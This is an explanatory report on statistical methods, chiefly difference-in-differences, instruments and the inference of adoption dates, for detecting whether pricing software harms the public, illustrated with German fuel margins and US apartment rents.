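# Observational methods for detecting that a deployed optimizing system harms the public

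## What has to be shown, and the basic designs

Many companies let software set their prices, the pay they offer or the bids they submit. People outside the company can rarely read the code or decide who uses it. Economists, computer scientists and regulators therefore use observational methods to find out whether the software harms the public, inferring harm from prices, pay, dates of adoption and whatever else they can see. Suppose two filling stations on opposite sides of a road start using pricing software in the same month, and a year later both charge more for petrol. To establish harm, an investigator would have to show that the software caused the rise and that the public lost by it.

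These facts alone don't establish either claim. The price of crude oil may have risen over the year, or a third station nearby may have closed. The owners may have bought the software because they expected demand to rise. And even if the software did raise prices that year, it may lower them the next, when fewer people are driving.

An optimizing system is software that chooses prices, pay, bids or other actions to raise a measured objective. Pricing software for filling stations, for example, sets prices to raise profit. Vendors publish little about their algorithms, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an article on German filling stations, describes the general pattern from promotional material. The software trains on past prices, rivals' prices, sales and costs. It then sets a price, records what sells, and uses the result to choose the next price. Vendors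 say that most adopters (the firms, buildings or stations that have started using a system) let it run without human intervention.

The system pursues the company's objective, which may or may not align with other people's interests. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on how outsiders can push back against such systems, distinguishes the provider's utility, the value the company extracts, from social utility, the value to people and their surroundings. In one of its examples, heavy use of route-finding apps such as Waze can worsen congestion for all drivers, including those who never installed one. Looking for harm only among a system's customers can therefore miss the people it hurts.

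### Three separate claims

An accusation of harm combines three claims. The causal claim is that the system changed some outcome, such as the price of petrol. The harm claim is that this change left people worse off. The mechanism claim is that the harm came about in a particular way, for instance because two stations stopped undercutting each other. Evidence for one claim can be strong while evidence for the others is weak or missing.

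Showing harm takes more evidence than showing that a system raised prices in one period, because the same system may lower them in another. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared US apartment buildings that used rent-setting software with buildings of similar quality in the same metropolitan area that did not. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, the adopters charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and left more apartments empty. Someone with data from the recovery alone might have reported harm and missed the lower rents during the recession. The harm claim therefore needs data from the whole cycle and some account of how many tenants were renting in each part of it.

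A study also needs an outcome that bears on people's welfare. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, warn that evaluators tend to pick whatever a digital platform already records, and they ask researchers to explain how such a measure relates to welfare. Studies of fuel pricing usually use the margin, which is the retail price minus the wholesale cost. This removes movements in the price of oil and leaves roughly what motorists pay for everything else, so it measures their losses fairly well. Pay per trip is a worse measure of ride-hailing drivers' losses because it leaves out the unpaid time they spend waiting.

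Totals can also mislead. In a case study of conversational AI and self-harm in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), estimated incidents rose between two periods, but use of the systems rose faster, so harm per use fell. The framework also calls for net figures, which subtract any harm that a system prevented by displacing something worse.

Whether the public is "worse off" depends on the comparison. Most studies of adoption compare a market with the same market without the system. Kulynych and colleagues use a stricter benchmark, the social utility of the system a company would run if it knew and weighed everybody's interests. A pricing system that cuts waste but passes little of the saving to customers could do well on the first comparison and badly on the second. *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (White House, 2024) uses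 a third benchmark. It estimates only the cost of price coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents, so its figure does not show what rents would be if landlords stopped using the software.

Coordination here means any decisions consistent with competitors maximising their joint profit, whether or not they agreed to anything. It is the mechanism that worries competition authorities most, and it is hard to identify because other mechanisms also raise prices. The software may track wholesale costs more closely, predict demand better, or charge more to customers who will tolerate it. Clark and Ershov accept that showing that adoption raises margins would not by itself establish collusion. The same problem arises with rents. In a recovery, faster reaction to the market and coordination among landlords both predict higher rents and lower occupancy, so Calder-Wang and Kim could not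 separate the two using those years alone. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, add that pooling data may change the rents landlords charge even if they don't collude.

The law treats these mechanisms differently, even though tenants and drivers pay the same under each. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that existing competition law covers firms that explicitly agree to collude through software, but in most jurisdictions does not cover firms that adopt software independently, even if their programs then learn to keep prices high.

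### The missing comparison

To show that the system caused harm, a study must compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people or markets without the system. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and the designs in this field differ mainly in what they use in its place.

The crudest design compares average outcomes before and after a system's launch and credits the difference to the launch. Wilder and Zhou give a hypothetical case in which an organisation's results had been improving for some time before a launch. The average after the launch is higher than the average before it, but lower than the old trend would have produced, so the system made things worse. The same design can just as easily make a harmless system look harmful. If fuel margins were already climbing, people using this comparison would wrongly attribute the increase to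 whatever software the stations bought that year.

Stations that did not buy the software offer a better substitute, because they faced the same oil price and much the same economy. But owners choose whether to adopt, and those who do may differ from those who do not in ways that also affect their margins. They may be better managers, or have busier sites. This problem, called selection into adoption, can bias a comparison in a direction that nobody expects, which is a reason not to correct for it by guesswork. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (Nobel Prize, 2021) describes a standard example from schooling. Among US men of one generation, each extra year of education went with about 7% higher earnings. Most people would expect this figure to overstate the benefit of schooling, since able and ambitious people stay in school longer and would have earned more anyway. But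 when the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger found a way around the selection problem, their estimate was 9%.

An instrument is a factor that shifts adoption but affects the outcome only through adoption. In Angrist and Krueger's study, schooling took the place of adoption, and the instrument was season of birth, which is a matter of chance. Pupils born early in the year reached the legal leaving age sooner and got slightly less schooling on average.

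Invented numbers show how the method works for fuel. Suppose that some petrol brands subsidise pricing software for their stations and other brands, alike in every other respect, do not. Of the stations in the subsidising brands 60% adopt, against 20% in the rest, and average margins are 8.9 and 8.5 cents per litre. The subsidy moved adoption by 40 percentage points and margins by 0.4 cents, so the implied effect of adoption is

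(8.9 − 8.5) ÷ (0.60 − 0.20) = 1.0 cent per litre.

This answer applies only to stations that adopted the software because of the subsidy, not to those that would have bought it anyway or those that no subsidy would have persuaded. It is also invalid if the subsidy affected margins other than through adoption of the software. For example, if the subsidising brands had told their stations to stop discounting at the same time, the calculation would attribute the effect of that order to the software.

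Actual studies use similar instruments. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in the full study behind Clark and Ershov's article, used adoption by a station's brand headquarters. Calder-Wang and Kim used a management company's exposure to the software in other metropolitan areas. Both designs assume that decisions at head office or in another city affected local prices only through local adoption of the software. Data can make this assumption more or less plausible but cannot prove it.

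### Difference-in-differences

The most common design combines the two imperfect substitutes, the adopters' own past and the non-adopters' present. Difference-in-differences is the change among adopters minus the change among non-adopters over the same period:

estimate = (adopters after − adopters before) − (non-adopters after − non-adopters before)

Take another invented example, with average margins in cents per litre.

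| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 8.0 | 9.5 | +1.5 |
| Non-adopters | 8.2 | 8.9 | +0.7 |

The estimate is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 cents. A before-and-after comparison of adopters would have given 1.5, and a comparison of the two groups afterwards would have given 0.6. The calculation assumes that without the software, the adopters' margin would have gone from 8.0 to 8.7.

That guess rests on the assumption of parallel trends, that adopters and non-adopters would have changed equally without the system. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of the method, write it as

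E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | adopters] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | non-adopters],

where Y₁(0) and Y₂(0) are the outcomes that a unit would have had without the system in the earlier and later period, and E is the average. The two groups may differ in level. If the adopters sit on motorways and have always earned two cents more, the subtraction removes the gap. What does the damage is a difference in how the groups were going to change.

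The table is equally consistent with several different true effects. Suppose the adopters sought software because they had just had an unusually poor year, and their margins would have recovered by 1.2 cents without it. The true effect is then 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3 cents, less than half the estimate. If their margins would have recovered by 1.5 cents anyway, the software had no effect. If instead a new competitor was about to put pressure on the adopters, so that their margins would have risen by only 0.2 cents without the software, it added 1.3 cents.

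The choice of units also matters. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms, that is, in proportional terms. This makes little difference in the table because the two groups start close together. But if the adopters started at 12.0 cents and rose to 13.5, the estimate would depend on the units. Assuming they would otherwise have matched the non-adopters' growth in cents, the estimate is still 0.8. Assuming they would have matched the non-adopters' percentage growth, they would have reached about 13.0 without adopting, and the estimate falls to about 0.5.

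Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the two groups moved together for some time before adoption. The table covers only one period before adoption and one after, which *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020) notes is too little to judge whether the assumption is plausible. Longer records help, but Roth and colleagues warn that statistical tests for diverging trends often lack the power to detect them, so passing one is only weak reassurance.

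A better defence of parallel trends starts from why units adopted the system. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) prove in *Selection and parallel trends* that, for any given kind of selection, parallel trends holds exactly when the change units would have experienced without adopting is unrelated, on average, to their reasons for adopting. The assumption is probably safe if owners adopt because head office is keen on technology, but it fails if they adopt after a bad year and results tend to recover from bad years anyway. The paper also tests difference-in-differences on a US job-training programme whose effect had been measured in an experiment. Without adjustment for participants' characteristics, the estimate differed from the experimental result by a large and statistically significant amount. Adjustment reduced the difference.

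Two further assumptions get less attention. The first is that adopters do not change their behaviour before the recorded date. The second, called no interference, is that one unit's adoption does not affect the units used for comparison. The stations on opposite sides of the road would break the second assumption if only one of them had adopted, because the other could see its higher price and follow it. If 0.3 of the non-adopters' 0.7 cents came from following adopters, the true effect is 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1 cents, and the estimate of 0.8 is too low.

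Units also tend to adopt at different dates, which is called staggered adoption. The traditional regression for such data can compare new adopters with earlier ones, and in bad cases it gives a negative estimate when every true effect is positive. Econometricians have built several replacements. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and found that two of the newer methods reversed the sign of the estimate in 12.0% and 14.9% of comparisons. Much of that was statistical noise. He estimated the chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 0.7% to 2.4%. The newer methods still assume parallel trends, as the old one did, and his analysis does not account for failures of that assumption. In a study of pricing software, the choice of comparison group therefore usually deserves more suspicion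 than the choice of estimator.

### Audits, natural experiments and conduct tests

Other designs do not require a panel of adopters and non-adopters. In an audit study, researchers send controlled requests to a system or collect its users' records to infer how it behaves. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) distinguishes audits that use programs posing as users, which let the researcher vary one input at a time, from audits that rely on volunteers' data, which do not allow that control. Such audits document effects well, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) cautions that they offer limited insight into the mechanism behind those effects.

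A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes exposure to a system for some units and not others. In the classic case, New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in the two states. For an optimizing system, the event might be a ban or an outage.

Conduct tests address the mechanism claim. The researcher estimates how customers respond to prices, calculates the markups that competition and coordination would each imply, and compares how well each set of markups explains the observed decisions. Researchers can seldom observe true markups, so the test also needs instruments, which *Testing Firm Conduct* (2023) requires to be unrelated to the firms' unobserved costs.

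### Why fuel, rentals and rides

All of these methods need frequent, measurable outcomes, and most also need some units that use the system and some that don't. Few markets supply both, but the German retail fuel market does, largely because of a rule made for other purposes. Since August 2013, stations have had to report price changes in real time to a public authority, so Assad, Clark and colleagues could use prices from every station in the country from 2016 to 2018 in their 2021 draft. Wholesale costs are known, so margins are easy to compute. Some stations adopted pricing software and others did not, both in places with a rival and in places without one. The study could therefore compare these groups, and it found that margins rose only where a station had competition.

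The data on US rental housing are less frequent but cover a longer period. Calder-Wang and Kim used annual rents and occupancy rates for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019, a period that included a deep recession and the recovery. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings had adopted pricing software. White House analysts found that its use varied widely between metropolitan areas.

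Comparing adopters with non-adopters is harder in ride-hailing, because the platform's own software prices every trip for every driver on the app. But each trip produces a record of the fare, the driver's pay and the time, and riders and drivers can keep their own copies, which is why much of the evidence comes from audits using test accounts and drivers' records. Researchers can also compare places where a platform has changed its fare or pay system with places where it has not yet done so.

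The price disclosure that makes fuel markets easy to study may also make them unusual. Clark and Ershov observe that it gives algorithms training data and a perfect view of rivals' prices. Software should learn most easily under these conditions that undercutting is unprofitable, so a result from German filling stations may overstate what happens in markets where rivals' prices are harder to see. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, report that researchers still dispute how much of a threat self-learning pricing algorithms pose in other markets.

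## Establishing who uses the system and since when

A study that compares adopters with non-adopters needs to know which firms use the software and when each one started. Companies rarely publish either fact. *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022) gives this secrecy as a key reason why economists had no evidence from real markets linking such software to higher prices. Fuel retailers say little about their pricing technology, and most vendors are private companies that say little about their customers, so outsiders cannot estimate a vendor's market share.

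The information that does surface may conflict. In December 2017 the German trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that filling stations had been able to buy software from a Danish company, a2i Systems, since that summer. Harrington (2024) writes that stations in Germany adopted it widely. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

Researchers have therefore had to infer who adopted a system, and when, from changes in firms' behaviour or from scattered public statements. Anyone studying battery-bidding software or AI coding agents has to do the same.

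### Dating adoption from German fuel prices

The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, keeps the price register used in the fuel study. According to its *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*, the register covers diesel and two grades of petrol, and the authority passes the prices on to services that help motorists find cheap fuel. Stations must report a price change within one minute. Assad and colleagues obtained the records from one of these services and focused on Super E5, the most widely sold petrol.

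The register shows what each station charged at any minute, but not whether a person or software set the price. The study therefore looked for abrupt shifts in three markers of pricing behaviour: the number of price changes a day, the average size of a change, and the time a station took to change its price after a rival did. The rival was the nearest station of another brand within one kilometre. These markers were chosen because vendors promise software that reacts quickly and continuously to the market. A station that changes its prices more often will also appear to respond faster, so the study adjusted response times for the number of changes.

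To date the shifts they used the Quandt likelihood ratio test, which looks for a break when nobody knows in advance when it happened. For each station and marker, it fits the weekly data with the equation

yₜ = α + β·Dₜ(τ) + γ·xₜ + εₜ,

where yₜ is the marker in week t, xₜ is the price of crude oil and εₜ is the unexplained remainder. Dₜ(τ) is 0 before a candidate week τ and 1 from that week on, so β measures how far the marker shifted at τ. An F-statistic then measures how much the shift improves the fit. The researcher repeats this for every candidate week, leaving out the first and last 15% of the period, where one side of the break would have too little data. The week with the largest F-statistic is the likeliest date of the break.

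The largest of about a hundred F-statistics is likely to be high by chance alone, so the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 8.68, rather than the roughly 3.9 that would suffice for a single date chosen in advance. The largest F-statistic exceeded 8.68 at almost every station.

| Marker | Stations tested | Stations with a significant break | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
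| Price changes per day | 13,022 | 12,919 | 6.2 | 9.1 |
| Size of a change | 12,974 | 11,603 | 2.7 cents | 2.9 cents |
| Response time | 5,646 | 5,227 | 63 minutes | 54 minutes |

A break in one marker is therefore almost no evidence that a station bought software. A station counted as an adopter only if its most likely breaks in at least two of the three markers fell within four weeks of each other. The introduction to the 2021 draft gives the share of stations that qualified as about 30%, but the count later in the draft, 3,323 out of 16,027, is about 21%. For more than half of the adopters, the average break date fell in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time vendors began promoting the software in Germany.

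Some of the matches are probably coincidence. The test covers about 109 candidate weeks, so if a station's breaks in two markers were unrelated and equally likely to fall in any week, they would land within four weeks of each other about 8% of the time. About 11,500 stations had breaks in both the number and the size of their price changes, so chance alone would produce around 900 matches on that pair. The actual number was 2,465. By this rough calculation, false labels could be common.

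In the final study, Assad and colleagues stopped using the size of price changes as a marker and added two others, the responses to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. They still required two breaks within four weeks, and about 20% of stations qualified. The new markers are probably more specific to software, since few station managers change petrol prices in response to the weather. The estimated effect on margins rose from about 9% in the draft to about 15%, though the change of markers may not be the only reason.

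### Piecing together adoption in US rentals

Calder-Wang and Kim could not have used the same method, because their rent data are annual. But US landlords often hire management companies to run their buildings and set rents, and these companies usually decide whether to use pricing software. One dated announcement by a large manager can therefore show that hundreds of buildings use the software, and since when.

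The study collected such announcements by hand. It started with archived copies of a website that listed companies using pricing software, based on surveys at a major housing conference between 2008 and 2011. The study also used press releases in which the two main vendors, RealPage and Rainmaker, named new customers. Web searches filled some of the gaps, since a few management companies had announced their adoption on social media. The study then matched each company to its buildings.

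The panel covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million apartments, roughly 80% of the rented apartments in large buildings in those metropolitan areas. A quarter of the buildings, containing 34% of the panel's apartments, were classified as having adopted the software by 2019, and all of the 20 largest management companies had adopted it. Unlike the fuel data, the panel also records which vendor's software each company used. This matters for coordination because two landlords who use the same program may share information through it.

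The main check on the panel uses the share of US rentals that RealPage disclosed. Based on that share, an estimated total of about 2.55 million apartments in the panel's 50 metropolitan areas should have been using the software in 2019. The panel has 2.42 million. The totals are close, so the panel probably does not miss many adopters overall. But this does not show that the panel identifies the right buildings, since missed adopters and false ones can cancel out.

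Two of the panel's assumptions could cause it to count non-users as adopters. The first is that a company never stops using the software. The evidence offered is that 96.5% of RealPage's users renewed in 2019, but if that rate held every year, about 30% of users would leave within ten years. The second is that whoever managed a building in 2019 had always managed it, because the building data name only the 2019 manager. If a company bought the software in 2008 and took over a building in 2015, the panel counts that building as an adopter from 2008, although someone else set its rents until 2015. This error is worst in the early years, which include the recession in which adopters appeared to charge lower rents.

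The label also does not show how closely managers followed the software. They reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the rents it recommends, so an estimate based on these labels measures the effect of subscribing to it.

### What wrong labels do to an estimate

If labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, their cost is easy to work out. Suppose the software raises an outcome by the same amount e wherever firms use it, and that without it both labelled groups would average m. A share a of the labelled adopters never adopted, and a share b of the labelled non-adopters did. The averages are then

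labelled adopters: m + (1 − a)e

labelled non-adopters: m + be

and the difference between them is (1 − a − b)e. With a true effect of 10, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the labelled adopters gain 8 on average and the labelled non-adopters gain 1, so the study reports 7. The same formula applies to difference-in-differences if m stands for the change that both groups would have experienced anyway. If a and b add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the estimate is zero.

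This is why researchers often describe estimates based on imperfect labels as conservative. Calder-Wang and Kim think their panel, if anything, misses some adopters, which would pull their estimates towards zero. Assad and colleagues make a similar argument and call their estimates lower bounds.

The argument works for direct comparisons of labelled groups, but random mislabelling has the opposite effect on the main fuel estimates because they use an instrument. In the earlier invented example, a subsidy raised adoption from 20% to 60% and margins by 0.4 cents, so the effect of adoption was 1.0 cent. If the labels miss 20% of true adopters and wrongly include 10% of true non-adopters, labelled adoption is 52% among the subsidised brands (0.8 × 60% + 0.1 × 40%) and 24% among the rest (0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80%). The measured gap in adoption shrinks from 40 to 28 percentage points while the gap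 in margins stays the same, so the estimate rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.28, or about 1.4 cents. The fuel estimates could therefore be too high even if every labelling error were random.

### Software, or some other change of strategy?

A harder problem is that the errors may not be random. The markers measure pricing behaviour, which a station can change for many reasons. In the direct comparison with a true effect of 10, the falsely labelled stations might have hired new managers who changed prices more often and raised the outcome by 15. The stations labelled as adopters would then gain 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 on average, and the estimated effect would be 11 − 1 = 10. If the software had no effect, the estimate would still be 0.2 × 15 = 3, all of it caused by the new managers.

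Something like this happened in Germany, where Shell began in 2015 to match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations for customers with its loyalty card. Shell and Aral, the two leading brands, changed their daily price patterns around this time. Their stations account for over 40% of the 2016 breaks in the size of price changes, and for about two-thirds of the stations where size and response time broke together in mid-2016. So a commercial policy can probably set off two markers at once. When the analysis was rerun without Shell stations or any station in the same postcode as one, the estimated rise in margins among stations with competitors stayed at 0.9 cents per litre. Without Aral it was 0.6 cents.

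The cluster of breaks in mid-2017 is also weaker evidence than it appears. Almost half of the breaks in the number of price changes came in that spring and summer, at some 6,000 stations. That is nearly twice the number of stations labelled as adopters. Either many adopters went unlabelled, or stations without the software changed their pricing too, perhaps because their rivals had it.

The study checked for this kind of imitation in postcodes with exactly two stations. In 390 of these nearly 1,300 markets, only one station ever qualified as an adopter, so a rival's adoption does not automatically produce a second label. In about 30 markets both stations qualified in the same month, and leaving these out made little difference. But imitation could take longer than a month, and in another 69 markets the second station qualified after the first. These 69 are most of the markets in which two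 adopters could be observed competing.

The authors also tried stricter or different definitions of an adopter. The table gives the estimated rise in margins in cents per litre.

| Definition of an adopter | Stations with a competitor | Two-station markets where both adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Any two markers within four weeks | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Number and size of changes, within four weeks | 0.5 | 8.4 |
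| Any two markers within two weeks | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| Any two markers, in both petrol and diesel | 0.9 | 2.8 (not significant) |

Response time can be measured only for stations with a rival nearby, which gives those stations an extra way to qualify. The definition based on number and size removes this difference. Under it, the estimate for stations with competitors falls by almost half but remains statistically significant. In two-station markets, the estimates all have the same sign, but their size is very uncertain. They come from about 100 markets under the main definition and about 30 under the one that requires breaks in both fuels. A rise of 8.4 cents would double the average margin.

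None of these definitions separates software from a new human strategy, since a new manager would probably reprice petrol and diesel together. The instrument doesn't solve this problem, because it uses the share of a brand's other stations that carry the label, and a new pricing policy from head office could change that share as easily as a software contract could. Broadband availability provides better evidence. Most of this software runs in the cloud, and stations were about 2 percentage points more likely to qualify as adopters once internet speeds of 10 megabits per second were widely available in their area. The link is small, but it suggests that at least some of the labels reflect software, since a new manager would not need fast internet.

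Dating adoption this way would be harder in Germany today. The real-time reporting duty still applied in April 2026 (Rengier and Preetz, 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*), but since that month stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon (Radio Hamburg, *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*). *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), a Bundeskartellamt release, describes far fewer price swings under the rule. A test spanning the rule's introduction would probably find a break in the number of price changes at most stations, whatever software they used. Assad and colleagues recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software in fuel retailing. A census would replace inferred labels with recorded ones, and could also show which competitors use the same program.

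## Comparing adopters with non-adopters before and after adoption

Once each station has a label and an adoption date, an investigator can compare the change in adopters' margins with the change at other stations over the same months. In their January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues did this with 448,221 monthly observations of German filling stations from 2016 to 2018. They measured each station's average margin in each month. To calculate the margin for each weekday, they averaged the station's price between 7am and 9pm, then subtracted taxes and that day's wholesale price at the nearest of eight refinery and storage areas.

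The basic equation is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + β·Dᵢₜ + γ·xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ,

where yᵢₜ is the margin of station i in month t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 once the station has adopted the software and 0 before. The station fixed effect αᵢ absorbs anything permanent about a station, such as a site on a motorway. The month fixed effect λₜ absorbs anything that moves all stations' margins together. The controls xᵢₜ include local weather, population, income and the number of competing stations in the postcode, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β is a difference-in-differences estimate that combines many stations and dates.

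By this estimate, adoption made almost no difference to margins. The authors did not trust this result because stations had chosen whether to adopt. Even in 2016, before the software was widely sold, the stations that later adopted it were in denser areas and faced more competition. In the draft, the authors argue that selection biased the estimate towards zero, and they give better management as one possible cause. But if well-managed stations adopted more often and were also improving their margins faster, the estimate would be too high. Selection could have hidden a real increase only if adopters' margins were otherwise falling relative to those of non-adopters. This could happen if, for instance, owners bought the software when a price war began.

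### The brand as an instrument

The main estimates therefore use an instrument, the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted by that month. The reasoning is that brand headquarters can subsidise new technology or train staff to use it, and that they decide this without regard to conditions at any one station. Brands have given only partial support before. When Mobil introduced contactless payment in the US in 1997, station owners had to buy pumps costing up to $17,000 and got $1,000 back on each. Partial support would explain why none of the five largest German brands had more than 40% of its stations labelled as adopters by the end of 2018.

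A station was 6.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted if the share of adopters among its brand's other stations was 10 points higher. The draft uses this link to estimate that adoption raised the average margin by 0.8 cents per litre, roughly 9% of the 8.3 cents that non-adopters earned. The average pump price rose by 0.6 cents. The draft also estimates the effect, in cents per litre, at different points in a station's month.

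| Day of the month, ranked by margin or price | Change in margin | Change in pump price |
|---|---|---|
| Low (5th percentile) | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Middle (median) | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| High (95th percentile) | +1.9 | 0.0 |

Prices rose on the cheapest days but not on the most expensive ones, so motorists who wait for a low price would have lost the most.

The margin on high days is less reliable. Among non-adopters it averaged 20.8 cents, compared with 8.5 cents at the 75th percentile, but pump prices at those two points differed by only 1.3 cents. The extra margin must therefore come mainly from very low wholesale costs on a few days, and some of those costs may be data errors. The median margin, which rose by about 8%, is more reliable because a few unusual days barely affect it.

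In their 2024 article, Assad and colleagues also use brand adoption as the instrument, but with the revised labels. They found an increase of about 15%, which would be roughly 1.2 cents on a margin of 8.3 cents. Changing which stations counted as adopters therefore changed the size of the estimated effect but not its direction, and 9% and 15% are better read as a range than as a correction.

### Where the brand instrument can fail

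The instrument fails if headquarters changed its pricing policy in some other way at the same time, and even a small change could badly bias the estimate. If two brands' adoption shares differ by 30 percentage points, stations in the brand with more adopters are about 20 points more likely to have adopted (0.65 × 30), so an effect of 0.8 cents per adopter implies a gap in average margins of only 0.16 cents. If the software did nothing, but this brand had also told its stations to discount less and that added 0.16 cents to their margins, the estimated effect would still be 0.8 cents.

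The study included two checks. In the first, a brand's adoption share was unrelated to the population, income and competition around its stations after allowing for brand size, which makes it less likely that local conditions drove the brands' decisions. In the second, the effect disappeared when each station's own brand was replaced with a random one, which makes a nationwide trend an unlikely explanation. Neither check can detect a brand that changed its pricing policy when its stations adopted. The study also tried leaving out Shell or Aral, the two most obvious candidates, but another brand could have made such a change.

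The 448,221 observations are also not all independent. The instrument varies mostly between brands, and the five largest brands run 43% of the stations. A decision by one of them affects hundreds of postcodes at once, but the draft's standard errors treat postcodes as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard error of 0.2 cents.

The alternative instruments are based on local internet access rather than brands. They measure whether connections of 10, 15 or 30 megabits per second were widely available around a station in a given year, and how strong and steady the signal was. Cloud-based pricing software needs a good connection, and fuel companies' pricing departments don't decide where good connections are available. With these instruments, margins again rose after adoption, by somewhat more than in the main estimates.

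Broadband can also be linked to margins in ways that don't involve the software. It may arrive first where incomes and traffic are growing, or help motorists find cheaper petrol. If fast internet makes adoption only slightly more likely, even small effects of this kind cause large errors in the estimated effect of the software. Suppose broadband raises the chance of adoption by 2 percentage points and, for reasons unrelated to the software, raises margins by 0.02 cents. An estimate based only on broadband's link to adoption would put the software's effect at 0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 1 cent, even if the software did nothing.

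Both instruments would have to bias the estimates upward, probably for different reasons, to produce a false increase. Their agreement therefore makes it more believable that adoption raised margins. It is weaker evidence of how much margins rose, because both sets of estimates rely on the same uncertain labels.

### Rents in recession and recovery

In the February 2026 version of the rental study, Calder-Wang and Kim compare adopters and non-adopters within the same market segment, meaning buildings in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range. They compare expensive apartments in Seattle, for example, with other expensive apartments in Seattle. The outcomes are each building's asking rent and occupancy rate, measured once a year. The table gives their preferred estimates of the effect of adoption for the years of recession and recovery. An asterisk marks estimates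 that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Year | Effect on rent | Effect on occupancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9% | +0.3 |
| 2009 | −3.7%* | +0.4 |
| 2010 | −0.7% | −0.2 |
| 2014 | +1.8%* | −0.6* |
| 2015 | +2.7%* | −0.7* |
| 2016 | +2.5%* | −0.6* |

The pattern in the recovery is well supported. For the recession, the authors report lower rents and higher occupancy, but only 2009 had a significant fall in rents, and none of the three recession years had a significant gain in occupancy.

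The authors interpret the recession result with a simple model of two kinds of landlord. Suppose a recession lowers the rent at which a building fills up from $1,400 to $1,300. Landlords with the software cut their rents to $1,300 at once. The others keep asking for $1,400 for a while and have empty apartments before they cut theirs too. When demand recovers and the market rent returns to $1,400, landlords with the software raise their rents immediately, while the others still charge $1,300. Faster adjustment alone therefore makes the rents of landlords with the software $100 lower than the others' in the recession and $100 higher in the recovery.

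Landlords who coordinate, by contrast, maximise their joint profit by holding rents up and accepting more empty apartments in good years and bad. Suppose that coordination adds $20 to adopters' rents throughout. The gap is now −$80 in the recession and +$120 in the recovery. An investigator who sees −$80 can infer that adopters adjusted faster, because coordination alone could not have made their rents lower than other landlords'. But an investigator who sees +$120 needs other evidence, such as a conduct test, to tell whether it comes from faster adjustment, coordination, or both.

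The recession result doesn't rule out coordination either, since the −$80 in the example includes $20 from coordination. Only about 6% of the buildings in the panel used the software in 2009, compared with 22% in 2016, so there were fewer landlords to coordinate.

Adopters' rents may instead have been low because their buildings lost more demand in the recession. In that case, adopters would not have filled more apartments than their competitors. A clear gain in occupancy would point to a deliberate rent cut that attracted tenants. The preferred estimates don't show a clear gain, but the ordinary regression finds a small, significant gain of 0.3 points in 2009.

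The study's results are harder to interpret when it uses an instrument for adoption. The instrument measures how widely other management companies use the software in the other metropolitan areas where a building's manager operates. A manager who works mostly in places where the software is common is more likely to buy it. With this instrument, the estimated rent cut in 2009 grows to about 16%, but adopters' occupancy is lower than non-adopters' in all three recession years. None of these occupancy differences is significant at the 5% level. Landlords who cut rents by 16% should have filled apartments quickly, so either this estimate is far too large or their buildings had lost a lot of demand.

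Another result fits faster adjustment better. Adopters' rents were lower relative to non-adopters' rents in metropolitan areas where unemployment rose more and where incomes and house prices did worse. Software that adjusts rents to local conditions should produce this pattern.

The panel had about 570,000 apartments in adopting buildings in 2009 and more than 2 million in 2016. Assuming the same average rent throughout, multiplying each year's estimated effect by the number of apartments gives a total rent increase for 2014–2016 about four times the total saving for 2008–2010. This calculation is rough because it includes estimates that may be zero and uses asking rents, which many existing tenants do not pay. Still, most of the apartments priced with the software during these years were in the period when it was associated with higher rents.

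### Early adopters as a comparison group

The regression used for fuel is called a two-way fixed-effects regression because it has fixed effects for both units and dates. It can misestimate the effect of adoption when units adopt at different times and the effect changes after adoption. In this invented example, rents would have stayed at $1,000 without the software.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
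|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (from year 2) | $1,000 | $1,020 | $1,060 |
| Late adopter (from year 3) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,010 |
| Never adopts | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The software adds $20 and then $60 to the early adopter's rent, and $10 to the late adopter's. These three amounts average $30.

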